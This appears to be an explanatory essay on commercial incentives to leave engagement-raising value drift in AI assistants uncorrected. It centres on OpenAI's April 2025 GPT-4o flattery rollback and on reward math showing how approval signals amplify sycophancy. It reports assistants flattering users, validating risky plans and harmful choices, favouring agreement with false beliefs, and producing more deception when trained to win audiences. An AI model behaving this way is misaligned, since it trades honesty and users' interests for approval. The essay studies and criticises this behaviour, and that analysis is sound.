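# Commercial incentives to leave engagement-improving AI value drift uncorrected

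## What is engagement-improving drift, and why might a company leave it alone?

Companies keep changing AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude after release. Engagement-improving drift is a change that raises users' satisfaction, their return visits or the time they spend, while making the assistant worse for some of those users or for other people. Suppose that in March a restaurant owner tells her assistant she plans to empty her retirement account to open a second branch, although the first still loses money. The assistant asks how long the first has been losing money and what she would live on if both closed. In June, after an update, she describes the same plan, and the assistant calls it a bold move by someone who trusts her instincts. She rates the June reply higher. If enough users do the same, the June version will look like the better product in the company's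 figures.

The June reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic when affirmation displaces independent judgement or a correction the user needed. By that definition, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, and politeness, warmth and genuine agreement are not sycophantic by themselves. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish between validating factual claims, evaluations and feelings; the restaurant owner received the second kind. They also point out that a human flatterer wants something, whereas an assistant's agreeableness comes from its training data and objectives. Any commercial motive must therefore belong to the people who train and release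 the system.

Engagement-improving drift is one kind of value drift, which is any change after deployment in what an AI system's behaviour favours, whether or not anyone intended it. An assistant that grew more cautious about medical questions would also have drifted, but probably not in a way that raised its ratings.

Post-training turns a base language model, which only continues text, into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes the base model on examples of good answers, then has it write responses to prompts, scores the responses, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, including signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test,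 which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their ratings and usage. Retention is the share of users who come back within a set period. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, counts a user as retained if he or she was active between days 8 and 14 after the first day of use.

### How a deployed assistant changes

Retraining on user feedback is the most direct route to engagement-improving drift. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would get a heart reaction, which users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions with real users, on at least a million prompts each. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. Compared with the version trained without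 hearts, the rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent when hearts had a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent when they had a weight of 0.3. The helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' judgements, fell by 4 and 16 percent respectively. Engagement-improving drift would leave roughly this pattern in a developer's own data, although a lower score from a reward model does not prove that any user came to harm.

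A company can get a similar result without training on approval, by choosing among release candidates. Its teams build versions that differ for many reasons, and it releases the one that test users prefer. Over many updates, this works like a slow form of training because the traits test users favour accumulate. Companies have frequent opportunities to make this choice. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Han and colleagues suggest using their heart predictor to screen releases, because across ten model versions its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts later measured in live tests. They add that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. A company can also select among single replies. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues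 had a companion chatbot discard candidate replies that scored low on a model of engagement. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention rose by more than 30 percent.

Memory alters the assistant for one user at a time by condensing past conversations into a profile and supplying it to the model with each new question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice from five models with and without each student's material. Memory profiles raised the rate of over-agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which covers three memory systems and five models, attributes part of the problem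 to the extraction of memories. Models that worked from extracted memories were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats. One plausible reason is that a summary keeps the user's beliefs but drops the discussion in which they were challenged. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad increase in its own product.

The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to edit its system instructions, the text it receives before each conversation. This requires no training. OpenAI used such an edit to reduce the flattery of its April 2025 GPT-4o update while it prepared to restore the older version. A similar edit could just as easily make an assistant more agreeable.

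In most documented cases, developers changed the assistant between versions, so the drift can be explained without a model that alters itself. Personal agents that write their own memory are the closest to an exception. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents a benchmark for sycophancy that persists in these agents, because a sycophantic judgement, once stored, can affect later sessions. But developers still decide what these agents may store and when they retrieve it.

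### Values or only style

Whether changes like these reach an assistant's values or only its manner is disputed. OpenAI's first statement on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described adjustments to a "default personality" but also called the resulting replies "disingenuous", which is a complaint about honesty. Han and colleagues found that their heart-trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while response length barely changed, and concluded that the signal mainly affects personality. The same models also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and for the restaurant owner, the questions were the useful part of the March reply. But the count includes stock closers such as offers of further help, so it does not settle much.

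The most systematic evidence comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, who use the phrase for shifts in a model's expressed values in the course of training. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, immigration and abortion among them, to successive snapshots of a model and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. A model's value on a topic *T* is then its average probability of taking each stance *s*, and the magnitude of drift between snapshots *t* and *t′* is the difference:

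M(s, T) = v_t′(T, s) − v_t(T, s)

Fine-tuning on example answers caused most of the drift. In one small Llama model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that increase came in the first tenth of fine-tuning. Later training on preferences usually changed little, although one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to take the same stance. When they built pairs whose stances differed, preference training did reshape the model's values.

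This gives only limited support to the view that training on approval affects style alone. Opinions on public questions differ from conduct toward the person asking, and a model could keep its position on immigration while it went from questioning bad plans to praising them. The contrast that Bhatia and colleagues had to build artificially would also arise naturally wherever users reliably preferred the agreeable answer to the frank one. The design of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows that agreement and tone can vary separately. Its experiments gave every version of the assistant identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how it responded to participants' views. A more bubbly manner that leaves nobody worse off does not count as engagement-improving drift.

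### When engagement reflects usefulness

A company that retains more users after an update may have improved its product, since people return to an assistant that fixes their code, or users may be returning because they feel flattered. The statistics rarely distinguish the two explanations. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of retention. Either flattery or good service could produce that correlation.

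Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that showed users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, presumably because people who had not found what they wanted searched again. Judged by those two metrics alone, Bing should have kept the bug. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook on online experiments, therefore treats revenue as an insufficient measure on its own, and reports that Bing weighs it against measures of user experience such as sessions per user.

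Choosing a measure is harder for a chatbot, because a long conversation may mean that it is serving the user well or that something is wrong. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), from the developers of a companion app, concedes that retention may not match what is truly of interest, then substitutes average time spent, which is open to the same doubt. The usual metrics also don't always move together. In Meta's test, the model trained most heavily to earn hearts collected the most, but the share of its messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent. Users apparently give hearts at the end of pleasant chats, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. Its developers regarded this as a flaw that could reduce engagement in the longer run.

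Anthropic proposes a different test in its published guidance for Claude. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", and the assistant should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be content never to learn how to write it, but a person who has asked to improve may want to learn. The distinction is sensible, but usage logs do not show which kind of reliance is occurring, so a company would have to question users some time afterwards or have people judge the conversations on their merits.

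### What it takes for the drift to stay

A company has a commercial reason to leave drift in place only if three conditions hold. First, the drift has to raise a metric that the company watches, since otherwise an A/B test gives it no reason to prefer the new version. Second, the metric has to miss the harm, because the harm affects too few users to move an average, appears after the test has ended, or falls on third parties such as the restaurant owner's family. Third, correcting the drift has to require engineering work, lower ratings or drive away users who liked the warmer replies. The company's financial calculation includes only the harm that comes back to it through departing users, lawsuits, fines or bad press, not the total harm to users. Correction is profitable when those losses exceed the revenue the company gives up plus the cost of the fix.

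*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages adoption and engagement. This is too sweeping, because it assumes that little of the harm ever affects the developer. But there is evidence that approval ratings can miss the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. About 0.076 percent had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, most often through sycophantic validation. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. The data are observational, so they cannot show how the same users would have rated a franker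 reply. Still, a company that relied on these ratings would have counted these conversations in the assistant's favour.

A company in this position may not see the harm. It tracks approval and usage, both look good, and nobody has built a test for flattery. The remedy is better measurement, by the company or by outsiders. Sharma and colleagues provided Anthropic, where two of them worked, with such measurements, and a developer that has them can no longer claim to be unaware of the general pattern.

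The problem is different when people inside the company suspect harm but the metrics look good. OpenAI released its April 2025 update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. More data may help in such cases, but the company mainly needs a rule about who can hold back a release and how much evidence they need.

A company may also know of the harm and tolerate it. In that case better tests would not help, and the remedy would have to change what the company stands to lose or impose a duty that it cannot trade against revenue. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a common theory among users that developers build in sycophancy on purpose to keep people engaged. The theory is a reasonable guess about incentives, but it is not evidence of what any company knew. Showing that would take internal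 records of a measured harm, a proposed fix and a decision to reject the fix to preserve engagement.

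## What happened when OpenAI released the version its test users preferred?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The company and the employees largely agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the flattery before the launch.

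### How HH won

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial because researchers had until then judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a company spokeswoman, defended it by saying that people return to a product they find useful.

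Engineers built many candidate versions, each with a slightly different recipe, to improve the model at science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI says the changes it was trying included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company kept the handful of candidates that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them with some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

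OpenAI's account is vaguer. The company confirmed that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and said that A/B tests generally look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It gave no results for HH and did not mention whether users came back daily. The claim that HH won partly on retention therefore comes only from the four unnamed employees. Neither account gives the size of HH's lead or the length of the test.

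Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH by talking to it, as it does with each new version. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH had felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI says instead that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both versions could be true if colleagues discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their test reports, and OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The difference matters because a manager who hears that the model flatters people has a much stronger reason to delay a launch than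 one who hears that its tone is a little off. Sycophancy violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update, and a week later called that the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists who authorised the release among the matters OpenAI had yet to explain.

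OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 April that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that day mention "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at steering conversations toward productive outcomes. Neowin (2025) reported that the company published no new benchmark scores because it considered the improvements hard to quantify.

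### Why the checks failed

Offline evaluations put fixed sets of questions to a model before any user sees it. OpenAI's covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and HH did well on them, including those that tested behaviour. But no evaluation in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, so the good results did not show whether HH had become more sycophantic. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but the company had not yet made their work part of its release process.

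OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test ready before it released HH, the version its test users preferred. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was still working on its own when HH came out. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions on sycophancy. OpenAI seems to have lacked a test more because of its priorities than because of technical difficulty.

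The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, rather than on ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a bad business plan. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress and seldom to decide whether a model could launch.

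Testing the changes one at a time did not reveal the problem either, because each looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that a new signal based on users' thumbs ratings probably made the flattery worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined HH after the launch reached a similar conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

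A more basic flaw in the A/B test as a safeguard was that HH's flattery could itself have raised its scores. Adding participants would have made the estimate of users' preference more precise, but would not have shown what they were responding to. OpenAI said in its first post that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

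The vibe check did detect a problem, but it produced no score. OpenAI says it has experts talk to each model to catch faults that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so their disagreement with the numbers was no reason to discount their concerns. OpenAI could have delayed the update, given a few hundred poor plans like the restaurant owner's to both HH and the version it was replacing, and compared the answers. Instead, the company treated the favourable numbers as settling the testers' doubts, although those numbers weren't designed to measure what the testers were worried about. OpenAI has since promised that expert testers' judgements can block a launch.

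### From ridicule to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to tell someone it was proud of them for coming off medication, and another in which it apparently reassured a user who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. NDTV reported that when one user complained that the model was acting like a yes-man, Altman replied that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise. On Sunday he wrote that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

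Late that night OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the old and new versions, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI had previously told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, and now told it to be warm and honest and to avoid unfounded flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, at first blamed the system prompt for the behaviour. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause and that the edit was a stopgap.

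Instructions can moderate a tendency from training, but they may not remove it. The Decoder (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that fine-tuning for sycophancy embeds it in the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its output. OpenAI says the edit to the instructions dealt with much of the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

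OpenAI says it withdrew the version because two days of monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more weight on the anger of the company's most vocal users. These explanations are compatible, since public complaints are a form of feedback. But OpenAI has not said whether usage fell that weekend. If people were still coming back more often, the company gave up some engagement to correct the fault. If they had begun to leave, the company might have made the same decision a little later based on its ordinary metrics.

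Repetition may explain why the public rejected a version that test users had liked. According to a comment in Fortune, the more flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but users come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. Averaging may also have hidden strong dislike among a few test users behind a mild preference among most, and the few are the ones who write on social media. The full release also let people compare the answers they received. A participant in an A/B test who is told that his idea is brilliant may believe it, but he may have doubts after seeing the same praise for soggy cereal. The published evidence does not separate these explanations. Nor does it show that most users disliked HH, because the people who complained were not a random sample.

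Within days, vocal users exposed a problem that the A/B test had not revealed. But they had advantages that users will often lack. HH's flattery was funny and crude enough to show in a single screenshot, and it reached everyone in the same two days. Users would have much less to share if a model became slightly more agreeable with each update.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that GG was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. The dates support them, since OpenAI listed only two updates to GPT-4o in the two months before Altman's post, on 27 March and 25 April. "The last couple" therefore almost certainly included GG. Altman wrote the post on the Sunday, a day before the rollback began. GG may well have been more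 balanced than HH and still too flattering, but OpenAI's posts include no measurement of either.

OpenAI could have gone back to a version older than GG but, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. They do not attribute this explanation to a named person, though OpenAI did claim such gains in its release notes for 27 March, including simpler code that ran more reliably. A model's coding ability and conversational behaviour come from the same training, so OpenAI would have had to train a new version to combine GG's coding with an older version's behaviour.

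In this case, correcting the model more fully reportedly meant losing some of its ability. That is a respectable reason to keep a model, even for a company that doesn't care how often people return. It also means sycophancy can persist because it comes with abilities users need. A programmer who relied on GG, for example, would have had good reason to object to its removal, whatever she thought of its compliments.

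GG was now the default again. It had previously been the default for four weeks without a reaction strong enough to make OpenAI withdraw it. OpenAI said it was testing further fixes. Its release notes record no new change to GPT-4o's personality before August, when GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced it as the default, although the notes may not be complete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as a yes-man for some people throughout that spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. They do not match each case to a version, and some of the conversations began before HH existed, so the cases cannot show how much harm GG or HH caused.

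### Misjudgement or tolerance?

A case that OpenAI deliberately tolerated the harm would have to start from a measurement of it. The public record contains no such measurement for HH, because OpenAI had not built the test. It does show that experts gave a warning and that somebody judged it less important than the A/B results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that performance metrics outweighed vibes. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, from February 2026, is a harsher retelling, in which management overrode the team's concerns because engagement metrics took priority. The Times investigation does not establish that motive.

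The decision to launch HH is better described as a misjudgement of the evidence, but the misjudgement was not commercially neutral. OpenAI measured how often people came back and treated this as a sign of quality, but it did not measure flattery. A manager who sincerely believed that returning users were well served would have launched HH, and so would a manager who cared only about growth. The company had largely settled the outcome earlier, when it chose what to measure. A commercial incentive can therefore preserve drift even if nobody decides to accept harm to users.

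Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although that does not show that heavy use caused them. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but the team that monitored conversations was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

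All this makes it hard to say that the danger came as a surprise, but it does not show that anyone told the people who approved HH that this version would hurt users. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after GPT-5 had replaced it, and Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition that October, but neither event shows what he or anyone else was thinking in April.

The speed of the rollback is weak evidence in OpenAI's favour. By Sunday the company was being widely mocked, and even a company that cared nothing for its users would probably have withdrawn HH. The decision to keep GG is more informative, because OpenAI was under less pressure to choose either way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged the fault and an older version existed, but the company did not return to it, which comes closer to tolerating the fault. Still, the reported reason for keeping GG was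 its ability, not engagement, and Altman called the fault "annoying", which suggests that he thought of it as a nuisance.

OpenAI also rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Its explanation mentions no public outcry, so the company was evidently willing to reverse an update on internal evidence when it had a monitor for the problem. But the update was meant to improve the length of responses, and nothing suggests that it had raised engagement, so the episode does not show whether OpenAI would give up growth to correct a fault that only its own staff could see.

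The HH case also cannot show how often the version users prefer is the worse one. It became public because the flattery was so conspicuous. In August 2024, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update because ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" it, and admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. That update may have been better in every respect, or a little more flattering, and outsiders cannot tell which from the announcement. One company's experience is also weak evidence about others, which may collect different metrics or give their testers a veto.

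OpenAI's internal records could settle part of the argument about intent. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for documents on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Arizona sued that October, alleging that OpenAI concealed how agreeable ChatGPT was and that its design maximises the time people spend on it, as Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports. A subpoena is only a demand for documents, and Arizona has yet to prove its claims. The most useful records would be HH's full A/B results, the dated messages from the Slack channel, and whatever the person who approved the launch had read before approving it.

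## How does training on user approval produce flattery?

OpenAI attributed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company has not published how much weight it gave each signal, but the standard mathematics of this kind of training shows how an approval signal can make a model flatter people even while other signals still reward candour.

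### From ratings to rewards

Learning from preferences starts with people, who either compare two replies to the same prompt or rate a single reply. They cannot rate every reply a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. For comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

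P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Raters split evenly when the scores are equal, and about 73 percent of them choose A when its score is one point higher. A model of thumbs ratings can simply predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that it writes replies with high predicted scores. Developers also charge a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything people have rated. Let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to a certain prompt, and p(y) the probability after training. Training looks for the p that maximises

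average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/q(y))

with both averages taken over the trained model's replies. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β is the price of each unit of movement. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/q(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Solving for p gives

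p(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

A response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same result but uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β there gives the reward more influence. Real training algorithms only approximate the optimum this formula describes.

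For any two replies, the formula says that training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

### How a second signal tips the balance

Suppose the assistant can answer the restaurant owner in two ways. The candid reply, which asks about her losses, scores 1.0 on the developer's primary signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up. The flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight 1 and predicted thumbs-up has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w for the candid reply and 0.7 + 0.9w for the flattering one, which are equal when w is 0.6. The table uses β = 0.1 and a starting model that flatters her in one reply in ten.

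| Weight on thumbs-up | Candid total | Flattering total | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 2.7 | 23% |

Below a weight of 0.6, the candid reply has the higher total, but even at 0.3 the thumbs signal makes flattery about four times as common as it would be without the signal. A developer who checked only which reply had the higher total would miss this increase. The effect also depends heavily on β. At a weight of 0.8, flattery would rise from 10 percent to only 11 percent with β = 1, but to 94 percent with β = 0.02.

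The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as OpenAI believes happened in April. The candid reply stays ahead if the developer only adds thumbs-up at a weight of 0.3, or only halves the weight of the primary signal. If the developer does both, the two replies tie at 0.62, and any further weight on thumbs-up would favour flattery.

Thumbs ratings are still a cheap way to find broken answers, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But training on these ratings rewards pleasant agreement as well as good service.

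### When the learned reward favours agreement

A real model can agree or disagree in thousands of ways, so the effect of training can't be predicted from the difference in reward between two replies alone. Shapira and colleagues derive the general condition for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Training increases agreement if the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies is higher than the average over its correcting replies. The size of the increase also depends on how often the starting model agrees, and the increase is small if the model almost never endorses that falsehood.

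Because the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, training can favor agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while agreeing replies average 0.8 but one in a hundred scores 2.0. Training with β = 1 makes agreement rarer, but training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by more than 200, because the model learns to produce the rare replies that score 2.0.

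Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt toward agreement to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, since only those can separate the two groups' scores. Agreement can win a majority in most of these comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if an agreeing reply beats nine ordinary corrections 60 percent of the time but beats a tenth, excellent one only 1 percent of the time, the corrections have the higher average score. Balanced data can still produce the tilt, because raters who like to see users agreed with can reward opposite answers to users on opposite sides of a debate. The reward model then learns that agreement itself is good.

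Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. They did not test this, but it is relevant to thumbs ratings, which users give to replies to their own prompts. Users may also have money or pride invested in the plan they ask about, while a paid rater does not.

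Their experiments measured how often publicly available reward models favoured agreement with a user's error. They used factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

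These reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so optimising against them would make many answers more accurate. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce flattery. But the questions had right answers, which a reward model may be able to detect, whereas nobody could look up whether the second restaurant would succeed. In Meta's live test of training on heart reactions, Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These conversations involve few facts that could constrain a reply, though the increase in hearts does not prove that flattery increased.

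Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies. In the restaurant example, with a thumbs weight of 0.8, the penalty would be 0.10, the gap between the totals. It would only return flattery to the starting model's 10 percent. The method needs a detector that recognises agreement even when a reply only implies it, and training may produce replies that fool the detector. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is minimal but do not test it on a trained model.

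### Selection without training on engagement

A company that ships whichever version wins its A/B test is using the test result as a reward, even if training included no approval signal. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of N replies makes a trait more common if that trait is over-represented near the top of the ranking. The same reasoning applies when a company picks among models.

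Suppose engineers build five candidates whose tendency to flatter varies by chance and has a correlation of 0.3 with the metric in the A/B test. If both follow a bell curve, the candidate that scores highest on the metric will be about 1.16 standard deviations above average on it, and 0.3 times that, or 0.35, above average on flattery. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies just as widely, five updates will increase the assistant's tendency to flatter by about 1.7 standard deviations. It would then flatter more than about 96 percent of the candidates that engineers might have built in the first round, although nobody had asked for flattery or trained on engagement.

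Selecting a model version by user preference usually encourages flattery less than training directly on approval does. A company can choose only among the versions it has built, and noise in the test weakens the link between flattery and being chosen. OpenAI's HH release does not show the effect of selection alone, because OpenAI chose HH partly on users' preferences but had also trained it on thumbs ratings.

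Chai Research's 2023 companion-chatbot experiment, by Irvine and colleagues, is a cleaner case, because it left the chatbot's weights alone and used a reward model only to pick the best of four replies. They tried different definitions of an engaging reply, each with its own group of new users, and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
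|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest extra users. A company that selects for retention may therefore get an assistant that gives users less to object to, rather than one that drags conversations out. Irvine and colleagues did not measure honesty or users' wellbeing, so the experiment shows how readily selection changes engagement but not whether this harmed anyone. They planned to train the chatbot itself on users' conversations. By 2025, Meta and OpenAI were training general assistants on users' reactions.

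Users can also select the training data themselves. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of models, each on user-curated outputs from earlier models. They prove that this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody specified. In their experiments, the process improved planning, and later models found much longer plans than earlier ones. If users instead tended to keep and share replies that praised them, the unspecified reward would favor praise.

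### What models learn when they compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training models to win an audience's approval makes them less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Throughout, the models were instructed to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, each GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model only on the message the majority chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict what audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

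The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competed with its untrained version, and "sales" are choices by simulated shoppers. The sales and deceptive marketing figures come from different training methods, and the abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in harm. In the next table, the figures in each row come from the same model, trained with text feedback.

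| Task and model | Gain over an even split | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

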